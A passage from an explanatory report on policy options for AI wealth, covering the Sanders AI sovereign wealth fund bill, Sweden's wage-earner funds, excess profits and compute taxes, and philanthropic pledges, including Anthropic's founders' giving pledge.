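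Both places prevented some private oil fortunes from forming, but neither had to take an existing fortune from anyone. The Cato Institute raises this difference as an objection to an AI fund, as Gioino (2026) reports in *Bernie Sanders wants Americans to own a piece of AI*. Senator Sanders replies that AI companies also built their products on a public resource: the writing, art and code of millions of people. This supports some payment to the public, but it does not show why the payment should be half of each company. Chips and engineers also produced much of the value, and individual authors may have a better claim than the state.

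### Sweden's wage-earner funds

Sweden came closest to transferring most of its large companies' shares without buying them. In the 1970s its unions aimed for equal pay for equal work across companies, which meant holding back wages at the most profitable ones and left their owners with extra profit. In 1976 the main union confederation adopted a plan by its economist Rudolf Meidner to claim that profit for workers collectively. Each year, large companies would issue new shares worth 20 percent of their profits to union-controlled funds.

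If a company's annual profits equal 10 percent of its value, 20 percent of those profits buys new shares equal to 2 percent of the existing total each year. The funds would then own half the company after 35 years. Existing shareholders would receive nothing for their lost ownership, though the company would keep the cash to invest.

Business owners fought the plan for years, and tens of thousands of people marched against it in Stockholm in October 1983. The Social Democratic government passed a much weaker law that December. Five regional funds used money from a profits tax and a small payroll charge to buy shares on the stock market. No fund could hold more than 8 percent of the votes in a listed company, and payments into the funds would stop after 1990. The funds paid market prices, so shareholders who sold to them became no poorer. The funds owned only a few percent of the stock market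 when a centre-right government, elected in 1991, abolished them. Much of the money went to research foundations.

The original plan would work very slowly on an AI company whose value depends on future profits. If a company's annual profits equaled 1 percent of its value, the funds would need almost 350 years to own half of it. Anthropic would have issued no shares for the third quarter because it made a loss.

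### The Sanders bill

Bernie Sanders introduced a much faster plan on 18 June 2026. His bill, the U.S. Senate's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, would make each large AI company issue new shares to the Treasury until the government owned 50 percent of it. The bill covers companies with more than $200 million a year in gross receipts from AI data centres, AI chips and other hardware, large models or advanced robotics. Reason's *Bernie Sanders Proposes AI Tax To Give Everyone $1,000 a Month* (2026) calls the choice of gross receipts "a savvy move". Gross receipts ignore costs, so a company above the threshold would have to issue the shares even if it were losing money.

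The bill would give companies 90 days after it passes to separate their AI business from their other businesses. Google would have to split AI from its search engine, and SpaceX would have to split AI from rockets. The deadline looks unrealistic, because AT&T took two years to carry out its break-up in the 1980s. The bill also bars companies outside AI from owning AI companies. Google could still keep its chips, data centres and models together, because they all count as AI.

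A seven-member commission would manage the fund and vote its shares. The president would nominate the commissioners from lists drawn up by the leaders of the Senate and the House, and no more than four could belong to one party. The commissioners would have to promote worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency. They would elect as many directors as the fund's shares allowed. Those directors could put these goals ahead of profit, and shareholders could not sue them for doing so.

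Sen. Bernie Sanders's office, in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, estimates that the proposed fund would start with $7 trillion. Each year Congress could spend 5 percent of the fund's average value, or $350 billion, on direct payments and services such as health care. That is just over $1,000 per person, but only about 3 percent of what American workers earn.

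The companies may not have enough cash to pay the fund. Sanders said the money would come from dividends, but acknowledged that many AI companies were not profitable (*Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders*, Roll Call, 2026). Anthropic would need about $87 billion a year to pay its shareholders a 5 percent dividend on its first-day value, which is more than its yearly revenue of $68 billion at the third-quarter rate. The bill bars payouts that would require the fund to sell shares, but seems to allow voluntary sales. If the fund sold 5 percent of its remaining shares every year, its stake would fall from 50 to 25 percent in about 14 years.

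Roll Call considered the bill unlikely to pass a Republican Congress. If it does not become law before the current Congress ends in January 2027, it will lapse and Sanders would have to reintroduce it.

### What a 50 percent share issue does to a founder

Suppose a company has 100 shares worth $10 each, and its founder owns ten of them. The company then gives the government 100 new shares for free. The company is still worth $1,000, but each share is now worth $5. The founder's ten shares have dropped in value from $100 to $50, and they now make up 5 percent of the company instead of 10 percent.

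An Anthropic founder's stake would fall from about $23 billion to less than $12 billion if public ownership did not change investors' expectations. The founder's fortune could recover as quickly as after a 50 percent cash levy, but the public's half would grow just as fast.

The effect on votes would last longer. The bill requires new shares in every class, so Anthropic would have to issue a second copy of the founders' special share, which carries 50.1 percent of the votes. If the two copies split those votes equally, the founders would keep about 25 percent through their copy. The trust that elects most of the directors would have to share its power in the same way.

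Sanders's bill would give the government half of all shareholder votes, enough to block any decision that needs a majority. The government would usually be able to win a majority too, because many small shareholders never vote. Unlike a wealth tax, the bill would therefore reduce both a founder's wealth and their control of the company.

### OpenAI's fund and the government's existing stakes

OpenAI proposed a Public Wealth Fund in April 2026. The fund would invest in AI companies and other firms that use AI, and could pay the returns directly to citizens (quoted in Gardels, *OpenAI Proposes A 'Social Contract' For The Intelligence Age*). OpenAI did not say where the money would come from, and its *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) calls its ideas "intentionally early and exploratory". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had earlier suggested that companies above a certain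 size hand over 2.5 percent of their value in shares each year. At that rate, a fund that kept its shares would own half of a company after about 27 years.

By July, Altman was discussing a much smaller contribution. According to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI mulling giving US gov't a 5% stake in the company*, OpenAI would give the government 5 percent of its shares, worth about $42.6 billion, and every leading American AI developer would do the same. A 5 percent share issue would cost an Anthropic founder about as much as California's rejected levy on billionaires. Citing an unnamed source, Freifeld and Alper reported for Reuters that the government had not discussed a stake with Anthropic.

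The table compares the two proposals with the existing funds. The proposals' per-person figures assume 340 million residents, and the OpenAI row covers only OpenAI's shares.

| Fund | Value | Value per person | Yearly payment per person |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Norway | More than $2 trillion | More than $390,000 | None; the money supports the state budget |
| Alaska | $91 billion | About $120,000 | $1,200 in 2026 |
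| Sanders bill | $7 trillion | About $20,600 | About $1,030, if all of it went to direct payments |
| OpenAI's 5 percent | $42.6 billion | About $125 | About $6, at the same 5 percent payout |

The US government already owns shares in many companies. The Council on Foreign Relations counts $26.7 billion of investments in 30 deals since January 2025. The largest deal gave the government 9.9 percent of the chipmaker Intel in August 2025, mostly in return for subsidies it had already promised. That stake was worth $42 billion in July 2026, according to *The U.S. government invested $27 billion in corporate stakes* (Roytburg, 2026). The deal did not make Intel's other shareholders poorer, because the share price rose nearly fivefold.

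Stoll's *Trump Admin Eyes Government Stakes In 7 More Companies* reports that the administration has also signed letters of intent with seven more companies in the AI supply chain. Instead of owning shares in Nvidia, the government takes part of the revenue from some of the company's chip sales to China, according to CSIS's *Understanding Federal Equity Investments in Strategic Companies*. None of this money goes directly to citizens. Schena writes that it returns to the government without any specific use. eWeek's *Washington Wants a Piece of the AI Boom* reported that officials have considered putting AI shares into children's investment accounts or a sovereign wealth fund.

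In an interview published on 1 October, President Trump ruled out nationalising the leading AI companies, but said of taking shares in them, "I might. Maybe I could do that" (Stan, 2026, *Trump says the US might take a stake in OpenAI and Anthropic*). *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (Axios, 2026) reported that a deal would probably need an act of Congress, because the law behind the Intel stake covers only chips. The existing stakes may not be secure either. Fortune (2026) reported in August that market strategists expected more scrutiny from Congress and the courts if Democrats won the midterm elections.

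### Would a part-owner regulate less?

The security expert Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders share the senator's goals but disagree with his method. In Schneier on Security's *Bernie Sanders' AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan*, they argue that a government that profits from AI companies will want to protect those profits, and might weaken rules, suppress competition or promote AI where it does harm. They cite Norway, where they think dependence on oil companies has held back climate policy. Prospect adds that Norway still licenses new drilling in the Arctic.

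Governments can regulate industries they profit from. Norway, an oil producer, has done more than almost any other country to replace petrol cars with electric ones, and many governments restrict smoking while collecting tobacco taxes. Ordinary taxes also give governments a financial interest in the industries they regulate, including the tax on data centres' energy use that Schneier and Nathan Sanders prefer. But a fund tied to share prices creates a stronger conflict of interest, because a new safety rule could take hundreds of billions of dollars off the fund's value within a day, and voters would see smaller payments soon afterwards.

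OpenAI's offer came while the White House was still deciding when the company could release its most powerful models. A 5 percent stake would give the government a reason to approve releases but not enough votes to direct the company. The Sanders bill at least sets goals other than profit for its commission, but Congress writes most of the rules and would also spend the payout.

Schneier and Nathan Sanders also suggest that governments build their own AI models to compete with private ones. Switzerland has done this with Apertus, which is more transparent than the leading American models but much less capable. A public model would reduce AI fortunes only if it were good enough to take customers from private companies or force their prices down.

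### Political misuse and bailouts

A president could use the government's votes to reward allies or punish critics. In August 2025 Trump demanded that Intel's chief executive resign, then dropped the demand as the two negotiated the government's stake. If the government held half the votes in an AI company, a president who controlled the commission could replace the company's managers or press the company to help with surveillance.

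To prevent this, the bill would let the president remove commissioners only for serious failings and require the commission to publish its votes. These protections could fail, because in 2020 the Supreme Court struck down a similar limit on removing the head of the federal consumer finance agency, and one party sometimes controls the White House and both chambers of Congress. Non-voting shares would avoid the problem but leave the founders in control.

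In *Bernie Sanders wants the government to own AI companies* (2026), Kimball objects that the government would have a reason to keep AI companies from failing. The bill forbids using the fund's money for bailouts. Congress could still use other money, and would face pressure to do so if millions of households relied on the payments.

### The Takings Clause

The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids the government from taking private property for public use without "just compensation". Courts do not normally treat taxes as takings, and the Sanders bill calls its share issue an excise tax, a tax on an activity. Shareholders would also keep every share they own, because the companies would issue new shares.

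Taking part of each company still looks very different from an ordinary tax. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), the Supreme Court ruled that making raisin growers hand over part of their crop, 47 percent of it in one year, was a taking for which the government owed compensation. An AI company would have a strong argument that taking half its shares requires compensation too.

Congress could instead charge a cash tax and let companies choose to pay in shares. That would weaken the comparison with the raisins, but judges might treat it as a tax on property, which Congress would have to divide among the states by population. If the government had to pay market value for the shares, the fund would cost about $7 trillion and the founders would be as rich as before. A negotiated deal like Intel's avoids the constitutional problem, but the government has to offer the company something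 in return, and its most valuable offer may be lighter regulation.

### Effects on investment

The "one-time" tax would apply again whenever a company issued more shares, because the Treasury would receive an equal number for free. Suppose a company worth $100 billion, half owned by the government, sells shares to raise $10 billion for chips. The new investors will pay $10 billion only for shares worth that much, so the earlier private shareholders bear the cost of the government's extra shares. After the sale the company is worth $110 billion. The government owns $55 billion of it, the new investors $10 billion and the earlier private shareholders $45 billion, which is $5 billion less than before.

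Raising money by selling shares would therefore cost the private owners half of the amount raised. Companies would borrow more or build less, and paying employees in shares would also cost more. A new company approaching $200 million in receipts could delay the tax by limiting its sales.

Congress could fix much of this by exempting shares sold for cash, though the government's percentage would then shrink with each sale. The initial transfer does less harm to existing companies because it takes no cash from them. It would still make investors pay less for shares in future start-ups, unless they believed Congress would never repeat it.

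Critics quoted by The Center Square expect companies to move abroad. The bill would still treat such a company as American if its old shareholders owned most of it, or if its managers stayed and it did substantial business in the United States. But it could not stop researchers from starting new companies elsewhere.

### People in other countries

The bill describes AI as a product of "humanity's collective intelligence", but it would pay only people in the United States. If everyone contributed to AI, a novelist in Nigeria or a programmer in India has the same claim to payment as an American. If the fund's $350 billion a year were split equally among everyone in the world, each person would get about $43 a year. Foreign savers who own shares in American AI companies would lose half the value of those shares and receive no payment.

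Supporters can reply that Norway's fund also serves only its own citizens, and that other governments can make their own claims. A country could require companies to contribute shares in proportion to their sales there, as in the "supershares" plan for universal basic capital. The European Union has enough customers to insist on this, but if a small, poor country tried, an AI company could stop selling there.

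## Taxes on excess profits, compute and AI use

A government can take part of a company's profits without owning any of its shares. In both world wars, many countries taxed business profits above a normal level, at rates that reached 80 percent or more. Some economists and politicians now want to tax AI companies' profits in a similar way, or to tax the chips, electricity and output of AI systems.

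### How the wartime taxes worked

An excess profits tax needs a definition of normal profit. Wartime governments used either a company's earnings before the war or a fixed return on the capital invested in it. Suppose a steel company with $100 million of capital earned $12 million a year before the war and $30 million a year during it. If its pre-war earnings count as normal, the excess is $18 million a year, and an 80 percent tax takes $14.4 million. If normal profit is 8 percent of capital, the excess is $22 million, and the tax takes $17.6 million.

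*Excess Profit Taxes* (Hebous, Prihardini and Vernon, 2022) reports that 22 countries adopted some version of an excess profits tax early in the First World War. The table combines that paper's figures with those in *Innovation and pragmatism in tax design* (Billings and Oats) and *The History of Excess Profits Taxes* (Hodge). The American revenue figure for 1918 is a forecast by the Senate Finance Committee.

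| | Britain, First World War | United States, First World War | United States, Second World War |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rate | 50% at first, 80% in 1917–18 | 20–60% in 1917, up to 80% in 1918 | Up to 95%, with a tenth repaid after the war |
| Normal profit | Average of any two of the last three pre-war years, or usually 6% of capital | About 8% of capital; in 1918, average profit in 1911–13 if that gave a higher tax | 95% of average profit in 1936–39, or 5–8% of capital |
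| Share of government revenue | 32% in 1918–19 | About half in 1918, together with income taxes | 22% in 1943 |

British companies earned an average return on equity of about 10 percent before the First World War and 26 percent during it. After tax, the return rose only to about 15 percent, so taxes took roughly two-thirds of the increase. Billings and Oats cite a study of 30 companies which found that inflation and the post-war slump wiped out the rest.

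### Disputes, avoidance and repeal

A baseline of past earnings protects companies that were already very profitable, while a baseline of invested capital protects those with large assets. In the United States, the choice also affected how long the tax would last. Claude Kitchin, who chaired the House tax committee, wanted a permanent tax to restrain monopolies and favored the invested-capital baseline, which can also be used in peacetime. The Treasury preferred pre-war earnings, a baseline that made sense only for a temporary tax. One of its lawyers complained that Kitchin's version "exempts capital and burdens brains, ability and energy", according to Tax Notes. A Treasury study found that large corporations were inflating their capital to reduce the tax, which small businesses could not do as easily.

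High rates also encourage waste. At 80 percent, a company that spends £100 on something useless loses only £20 of profit after tax. Britain at first charged munitions makers a separate levy of 100 percent on profits more than a fifth above the standard. By March 1917 this levy had raised about £4.5 million, compared with £135 million from the general tax at 50 and 60 percent. Josiah Stamp, the official who designed the general tax, thought even 80 percent was probably above the rate that would raise the most money. Britain still charged 100 percent in the Second World War, but promised to refund a fifth later.

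Owners found many ways to pay less. Some drew up accounts for unusually short periods, and others merged with struggling companies whose high pre-war profits raised the baseline. A few asked the tax office to increase their old income tax assessments. Billings and Oats cite an estimate that the British tax took 34 percent of excess profits, although the average official rate was 63 percent. They still consider the tax a success, because it raised far more than its designers had expected.

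Congress repealed the American excess profits tax in 1921 and its successor in 1945. Treasury Secretary Fred Vinson argued that year that "normal profits and excessive profits look alike". Tax Notes concludes that these taxes survive politically only while voters see an emergency. A tax on AI profits would have to last far longer than a war to have much effect on fortunes.

### Why taxing rent should leave investment unchanged

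Excess profit is roughly the same as economic rent. Suppose investors can earn 8 percent elsewhere and a data centre costs $1 billion. They will build it if they expect it to earn at least $80 million a year after depreciation. If profit above $80 million is taxed at any rate below 100 percent, a data centre that earns exactly $80 million owes nothing, and a more profitable one still earns more than $80 million after tax. Investors therefore build the same data centres as they would without the tax.

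An ordinary corporate tax also falls on the normal return. If the normal return is r and the tax rate is t, a project that shareholders finance must earn r / (1 − t) before tax. A 21 percent tax raises the required return from 8 to 10.1 percent, so investors drop projects that would earn between the two.

Hebous and colleagues point out that an excess profits tax leaves investment unchanged only if companies get full value for their losses. This matters for AI companies because they spend heavily for years before they profit. Suppose a company spends $10 billion on a model, earns nothing for five years and then receives $16.1 billion. That is a return of 10 percent a year, which may be normal for such a risky project. If the company can deduct only the original $10 billion, an 80 percent tax takes $4.9 billion and reduces the return to 2.3 percent a year. If the unused deduction grew by 10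 percent a year, it would reach $16.1 billion and the company would owe no excess profits tax.

Companies that fail never use their deductions. Suppose ten start-ups each spend $1 billion, nine earn nothing and the tenth earns $15 billion. Together, their investors gain $5 billion before tax. An 80 percent tax on the winner's $14 billion profit would take $11.2 billion and leave the group with a $6.2 billion loss. If the government also refunded 80 percent of the other nine companies' losses, the group would still gain $1 billion. Norway gives refunds like this for oil exploration, but voters might object to paying billions to investors in failed AI companies.

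Neither wartime baseline fits AI companies well. Many of them made losses in earlier years, so with a baseline of past earnings, nearly all their later profit would count as excess. A baseline of invested capital would have a similar effect, because AI companies have low book values. Companies would then try to put high values on their patents and software, and a tax office would find those values hard to check.

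A temporary tax can also cause too much investment. If an AI company could deduct the full cost of a $1 billion data centre from profits taxed at 80 percent, the data centre would cost it only $200 million after tax. The company could then earn most of its profits from the data centre after the tax had ended. American companies invested much more around the First World War, according to *Financing investment spikes in the years surrounding World War I*, but wartime demand explains much of that.

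### What a profits tax would do to AI fortunes

An excess profits tax would have collected nothing from Anthropic for the third quarter of 2026, when it made an operating loss, even though its founders were about to be worth $23 billion each. Nvidia is already very profitable and would pay the tax immediately.

A tax can still reduce a founder's fortune before the company owes anything, because share prices depend on expected profits after tax. Suppose investors expect a company to earn $10 billion of excess profit a year, starting next year. If they require an 8 percent return, they will pay $125 billion for those profits. A permanent 80 percent tax would cut this to $25 billion, but a tax that ended after four years would cut it only to about $98.5 billion. Governments have repealed these taxes so often that investors might not expect a new one to last. Even a tax they believed was permanent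 would not reduce the founders' voting power in the company.

A profits tax would hardly affect small users or open models, which anyone can download and run. A developer that makes no profit owes nothing, and a company with little competition is probably already charging the price that earns it the most, so the tax would give it little reason to charge more. It is hard to decide which profits come from AI. Google, for example, uses AI in its search engine and earns money from the advertisements beside the results. Hebous and colleagues prefer a tax on every industry's excess profits, partly because wartime governments could not separate war profits from other profits.

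### Taxes on chips, tokens and electricity

A tax on the use of AI avoids the problem of measuring profit. Warren (2026) argued in *Why We Need to Tax AI* that the United States should tax AI and invest in people because the technology could greatly widen the gap between the very rich and everyone else. Faivre and Cen (2026) report in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* that she considered data centres' energy use in her call for a tax, and that Virginia lawmakers have approved what appears to be the first US tax tied directly to data centres' electricity use.

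Who bears such a tax depends largely on whether the supply of compute can grow. While chips are scarce, data centre owners already charge as much as customers will pay, so they have to absorb most of a new tax. Once they can add capacity freely, they will build less until prices rise enough to cover the tax, and customers will pay most of it.

**Compute.** If a chip rents for $3 an hour, a 10 percent tax would raise the price by at most 30 cents. A university group that trained a small model with 10,000 hours of chip time would pay up to $3,000 more. Developers who give away open models would pay too. A government could exempt small amounts of compute, but it would have to stop large companies from dividing their use among subsidiaries to qualify. The tax would reduce the fortunes of people who own chip and cloud companies, at first through lower profits on each chip and later through lower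 sales.

Growiec and colleagues also describe a proposal from the AI Futures Project, a research group, for countries to cap the production of chips and robots, sell permits to build them and share the money among citizens. The cap would make existing chips more valuable, so their owners could become richer unless they also needed permits.

**Tokens.** A token is a piece of text, often part of a word, that a model reads or produces. A fixed tax of $1 per million tokens would add 10 percent to the price of a model that costs $10 per million, but 200 percent to the price of one that costs 50 cents. It would fall hardest on users of cheap models, many of which are open. A tax set as a percentage of the price would avoid this. Either tax would encourage people to run open models on their own computers, where a tax office could not easily count the tokens. Developers could also avoid a fixed tax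 by making each token longer. Owners of AI companies would lose money only if they could not pass the tax on to customers or if customers used less AI.

A tax on data centres' electricity use would be the easiest to collect because utilities already meter it. However, Faivre and Cen warn that AI's share of a data centre's consumption is hard to separate. The revenue could help people living nearby whose bills have risen. In Ohio's data centre region, one utility told households to expect their bills to rise by $27 in June 2025, partly because of demand from data centres.

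But electricity is a small part of the cost of compute. Suppose a chip and its cooling use 1.5 kilowatts. A tax of 5 cents per kilowatt-hour would add 7.5 cents an hour to the $3 rental price, or 2.5 percent. To collect $1 an hour, the tax would have to be 67 cents per kilowatt-hour, several times what American industry usually pays for electricity. An electricity tax at ordinary rates would barely affect AI fortunes. It would raise costs more for small companies that use older, less efficient chips. If it covered only data centres, people who run open models at home would not pay it.

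In the United States, all these taxes avoid the apportionment rule that could block a federal wealth tax. Faivre and Cen add that Congress can pass tax laws by a simple majority, while many other bills need more votes in the Senate.

### If AI did all the work

Growiec and colleagues argue that what a government taxes will matter more as AI improves. In their model, output Y depends on physical capital K, which includes chips and robots, and on thinking, which people (H) or AI software (AI) can supply:

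Y = F(K, G(H, AI))

Production requires both machines and thinking. In an extreme case, each unit of output takes one machine and one unit of thinking. With 100 machines and 80 units of thinking, the economy produces 80 units of output, and extra thinking is valuable. If software raises the supply of thinking to 1,000 units, output rises only to 100 because there are only 100 machines. Another unit of thinking then adds nothing, so its price collapses, and nearly all income goes to the owners of the machines.

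A token tax would raise less and less in such an economy. If AI software earned 10 percent of national income, a 50 percent tax on it would raise 5 percent of national income, but only 0.5 percent if the software's share fell to 1 percent. Growiec and colleagues think a token tax could reduce income inequality more than a capital tax at first, because fewer people own AI software than other capital. In the long run, they expect a tax on chips, robots and other capital to work far better, provided the government shares the revenue equally and lets the payments grow with capital income.

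These predictions assume that AI can do every essential task and improves faster than human skills, and that people keep control of it. If some essential tasks still needed people, wages for those tasks would rise, and capital's share of income would level off well below 100 percent. Token taxes would still become less important, but taxes on wages would not. The model does not estimate how long these changes would take.

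The economic model also assumes that owners earn roughly what their software or machines contribute to output, which is doubtful for AI companies. A company with a much better AI model than its rivals could charge far more than the model cost to run, and software owners would then keep a large share of income. Anthropic buys much of its compute from others, so its investors are betting on something like this. If they are right, a tax on profits would reach its founders' fortunes better than a tax on compute. Under the economic model, those fortunes would instead shrink relative to those of people who own chips and robots.

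A compute tax could also slow growth by discouraging investment in the machines that limit output. The model leaves out how people decide to save and invest, so it cannot be used to estimate how much growth would slow. Growiec and colleagues cite other economists who favour taxing consumption while AI is still replacing workers, because a steady consumption tax does not discourage investment. But a consumption tax would take very little from a founder who has $23 billion and spends $20 million a year.

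### Data centres that have not been built yet

Data centres are hard to move once built. Suppose one brings in $3 billion a year and costs $1 billion a year to run. Its owner would still make money by keeping it open as long as the tax was less than $2 billion a year. But nobody would build another one there unless revenue after tax covered construction as well as running costs. Chips become outdated within a few years, so a country that taxed existing data centres heavily could soon have few modern ones.

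British officials faced a similar problem in 1916, when three jute manufacturers from Dundee complained that most of their competitors in India did not have to pay the excess profits tax, and said they were considering moving there. Stamp recommended doing nothing, because the government would lose less revenue if a few companies left than if it exempted every business abroad.

AI companies can often serve customers from another country, so a tax on local data centres would miss some of the AI that people use. Governments could instead tax AI services according to where the customer lives. Hebous and colleagues suggest a similar approach for profits, in which a company's excess profit is calculated worldwide and then divided among countries by sales. Using data from 2020, before the AI boom, they estimate that an extra 10 percent tax on multinational companies' excess profits would raise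 about $400 billion a year if companies did not change their behaviour. A country that taxed worldwide profits on its own would probably violate its tax treaties.

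## Giving fortunes away

An owner can give a fortune away at any time, while a government needs a law to tax it or to take shares in a company. A few very rich people have given away nearly everything they had. Most of the billionaires who have promised to give at least half are still far from doing so, and many have become much richer since promising.

### Carnegie and Rockefeller

Andrew Carnegie wrote in 1889 that a man who dies rich "dies disgraced". In 1901 he sold his steel company and received about $225 million in bonds. By his death in 1919 he had given away about $350 million, roughly 90 percent of his fortune, including the interest it had earned. The gifts paid for more than 2,500 libraries and a large foundation, the Carnegie Corporation of New York.

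John D. Rockefeller gave about $540 million to charity, but he also gave his son more than $450 million, mostly in the few years after Congress introduced the estate tax. Charity therefore got a little over half of what he gave away, and his family remained among the richest in the country.

The two men's charitable gifts together came to less than half of 1 percent of American wealth at the time, so their giving shrank their own fortunes without noticeably changing the distribution of wealth.

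Their foundations also gave them a new kind of influence, including over who could become a doctor. Congress refused to charter the Rockefeller Foundation, even after Rockefeller's advisers offered to let public officials veto its trustees, but New York State chartered it in 1913. A 1910 report for one of Carnegie's foundations called for higher standards in medical schools, and Rockefeller's money went mainly to schools that met them. Medical training improved, but many weaker schools closed, including five of the seven that trained Black doctors.

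### The Giving Pledge

In 2010 Bill Gates, Melinda French Gates and the investor Warren Buffett started the Giving Pledge, which asks billionaires to promise at least half of their wealth to charity, during their lives or at death. Nobody enforces the promise. Lichtenberg (2026), in *'The man who dies rich dies disgraced'*, argues that the pledge fails Carnegie's test.

The Institute for Policy Studies, a progressive think tank that favours taxing wealth, published the most detailed count, *The Giving Pledge at 15*. It covers 57 American individuals, couples and families who signed the pledge in 2010. By 2025, 32 of them were still billionaires and 14 had died. Seven had fallen below $1 billion mainly by giving money away, and four mainly because their assets had lost value or they had left or sold their companies.

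The 32 signers still on the list of billionaires were worth $908 billion, 283 percent more than in 2010, or 166 percent more after inflation. These figures leave out signers who gave enough to drop off the list, but including them would change little because many had only just been billionaires. Total American household wealth grew by roughly 170 percent before inflation, so the 32 also increased their share of it.

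Among living signers from 2010, only Laura and John Arnold had given away more than half of their wealth. The others can still keep the promise when they die, but of 22 American signers who have died, including some who joined after 2010, only eight had given at least half, though some estates were not yet settled. One of the eight, Chuck Feeney, gave away his entire $8 billion fortune while he was alive.

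Signing the Giving Pledge is a poor guide to how much someone gives. The investor George Soros never signed it but has given away 76 percent of his fortune, compared with 30 percent for Warren Buffett, who did sign, according to Forbes estimates reported by Fortune (2026).

Fast-growing shares make the pledge harder to keep. The 32 fortunes grew by about 9.4 percent a year even after their owners' gifts, so the owners would have had to give away another 8.6 percent every year just to stop getting richer. MacKenzie Scott, one of the most generous living donors, received about $36 billion in Amazon shares when she and Jeff Bezos divorced in 2019. *The Myth of the Generous Billionaire* (Fowler, 2026) reports that she has given away $26 billion and still has about $40 billion. Bezos gave away $629 million of Amazon stock in 2026, less than 0.3 percent of his stake (John, 2026, *Jeff Bezos gave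 away $629 million in Amazon stock in 2026*). In November alone, his fortune grew by about 25 times the value of those shares.

### What the donor keeps

The 2010 signers have given about $206 billion, 80 percent of it to private foundations. A private foundation is a charity that usually gets its money from one person, family or company and makes grants to others. The donor's family cannot take the money back or spend it on themselves, but the donor can choose the trustees, decide which causes to support, and vote any shares the foundation holds.

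The Ford family used a foundation to keep control of its car company. In the 1930s it divided the company's shares into 5 percent with votes and 95 percent without. The family kept the voting shares and left most of the others to the Ford Foundation, which then owned most of the company. These bequests avoided an estate tax of up to 77 percent.

Buffett wrote in *My Philanthropic Pledge* (2010) that his family would "give up nothing we need or want" by giving away 99 percent of his wealth. According to Fowler, more than $150 billion of Buffett's fortune is meant for four foundations run by Buffett's children.

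Donors also get large tax savings. *Gilded Giving 2026* (Collins, DeVaan et al., 2026) estimates that taxpayers cover up to 73 cents of each dollar the richest Americans give. Suppose someone owns $100 of shares that cost them almost nothing. If they sell the shares, a 20 percent capital gains tax leaves $80, and a 40 percent estate tax then leaves $48 for the heirs. If they give the shares to charity, they can save up to $35 in income tax, of which the heirs get $21 after estate tax. The gift costs the heirs $27, and the government loses the other $73.

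Many AI founders would save less tax by donating their shares. The income tax deduction is worth little to someone with a small taxable income, and a founder who never sells would not have paid capital gains tax anyway.

### The rules of 1969

By the 1960s, many members of Congress believed that rich families were using foundations to avoid tax and hold on to their companies. The Tax Reform Act of 1969 imposed three important rules, with penalty taxes for breaking them:

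- **Minimum payout.** A foundation must spend about 5 percent of its investment assets each year on grants and related costs. Congress first set a higher minimum and settled on 5 percent in 1981.
- **Self-dealing.** A foundation may not lend to its donor or buy from, sell to or rent property to them, even at a fair price. It may still pay the donor's relatives reasonable salaries for work they do.
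- **Business holdings.** A foundation and its insiders, such as the donor and close relatives, may normally own no more than 20 percent of a company's voting shares between them. If the insiders already own more, the foundation can keep only 2 percent. It usually has five years to sell shares it receives above the limit.

The holdings rule ended some foundations' control of companies, but at least one of the resulting sales helped create another private fortune. In 1977 the Irvine Foundation sold its majority stake in the Irvine Company, which owned a huge area of land in southern California. One of the buyers, Donald Bren, later took control of the company and became one of the richest property owners in the country.

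The 5 percent minimum payout matters less for active donors. In 2023, the foundations of living 2010 Giving Pledge signers paid out a median of 9.2 percent. For a foundation that pays only the minimum, the rule works like a 5 percent annual wealth tax. The foundation slowly shrinks relative to total wealth if it holds ordinary investments, but not if it holds AI shares that are rising fast.

A donor's control can also fade without any rule requiring it. The Ford Foundation sold its last Ford shares in 1974, and Henry Ford II left the foundation's board a few years later, complaining that its staff did not appreciate the business system that had paid for it.

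### Ways around the rules

A donor-advised fund is an account at a public charity. The donor deducts the gift from taxable income at once and later recommends grants, which the charity nearly always approves. No law sets a deadline for the money to reach a working charity, and a private foundation can meet its minimum payout by putting money into such a fund. In 2006 Congress extended private foundations' limit on business holdings to donor-advised funds, but not their payout rule. These funds also suit founders of unlisted companies, who can deduct the full market value of shares they give to one, but only the shares' original cost if they give them to a private foundation.

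Other donors use an ordinary company. In 2015 Mark Zuckerberg and Priscilla Chan promised 99 percent of their Facebook shares to the Chan Zuckerberg Initiative, a limited liability company (LLC). They get no tax deduction until the LLC gives money to a charity, but none of the 1969 rules apply to the LLC. This is especially useful to Zuckerberg because he holds more than half the votes at Meta, so a foundation of his could normally keep only 2 percent of the company, while the LLC can keep any amount.

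### Anthropic's pledges

Anthropic's seven founders have promised 80 percent of their shares to charity. *Anthropic's founders' 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* (Sataua, 2026) reports that they own about 1.69 billion shares together, so the pledge covers about 1.35 billion. At the IPO price these were worth $112 billion. The company's filing, quoted in *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026), describes the pledges as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent, so the founders can legally change their minds. They have not decided when to give, how much to give at a time or to whom. A lock-up agreement also restricts what they can do with their shares for up to a year after the IPO.

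A founder with a $23 billion stake who kept the promise would be left with less than $5 billion, but would still have a say over Anthropic's controlling vote.

The company has gone further than its founders by putting 846.8 million of its own shares, worth about $74 billion on 23 November, into a Public Benefit Fund. Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) explains that the board can add another 2 percent of the company each time the company's value rises by 50 percent above a baseline. If each 50 percent rise is measured from the previous one, a tenfold rise in value would allow the board to increase the fund from 5 to 15 percent of the company.

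But Anthropic wholly owns the fund, an LLC, so the shares have not yet left the company's control. They will reduce other shareholders' stakes only when the fund gives them away or sells them. When it announced the plan, Anthropic had not disclosed who would oversee the fund, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Leaves Governance Open in 5% Share Fund Plan Ahead of IPO* (2026).

About half of Anthropic's employees have also pledged shares worth an estimated $23 billion, and the company will match each share they give with up to three more. Most of these employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027.

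Much less money has reached charities so far. The company has committed $200 million to studying and responding to AI's effects on jobs, $150 million to a fellowship programme at nonprofits, and $50 million to organisations around San Francisco. Four local groups had received the first $500,000 of the $50 million by late November.

### The OpenAI Foundation

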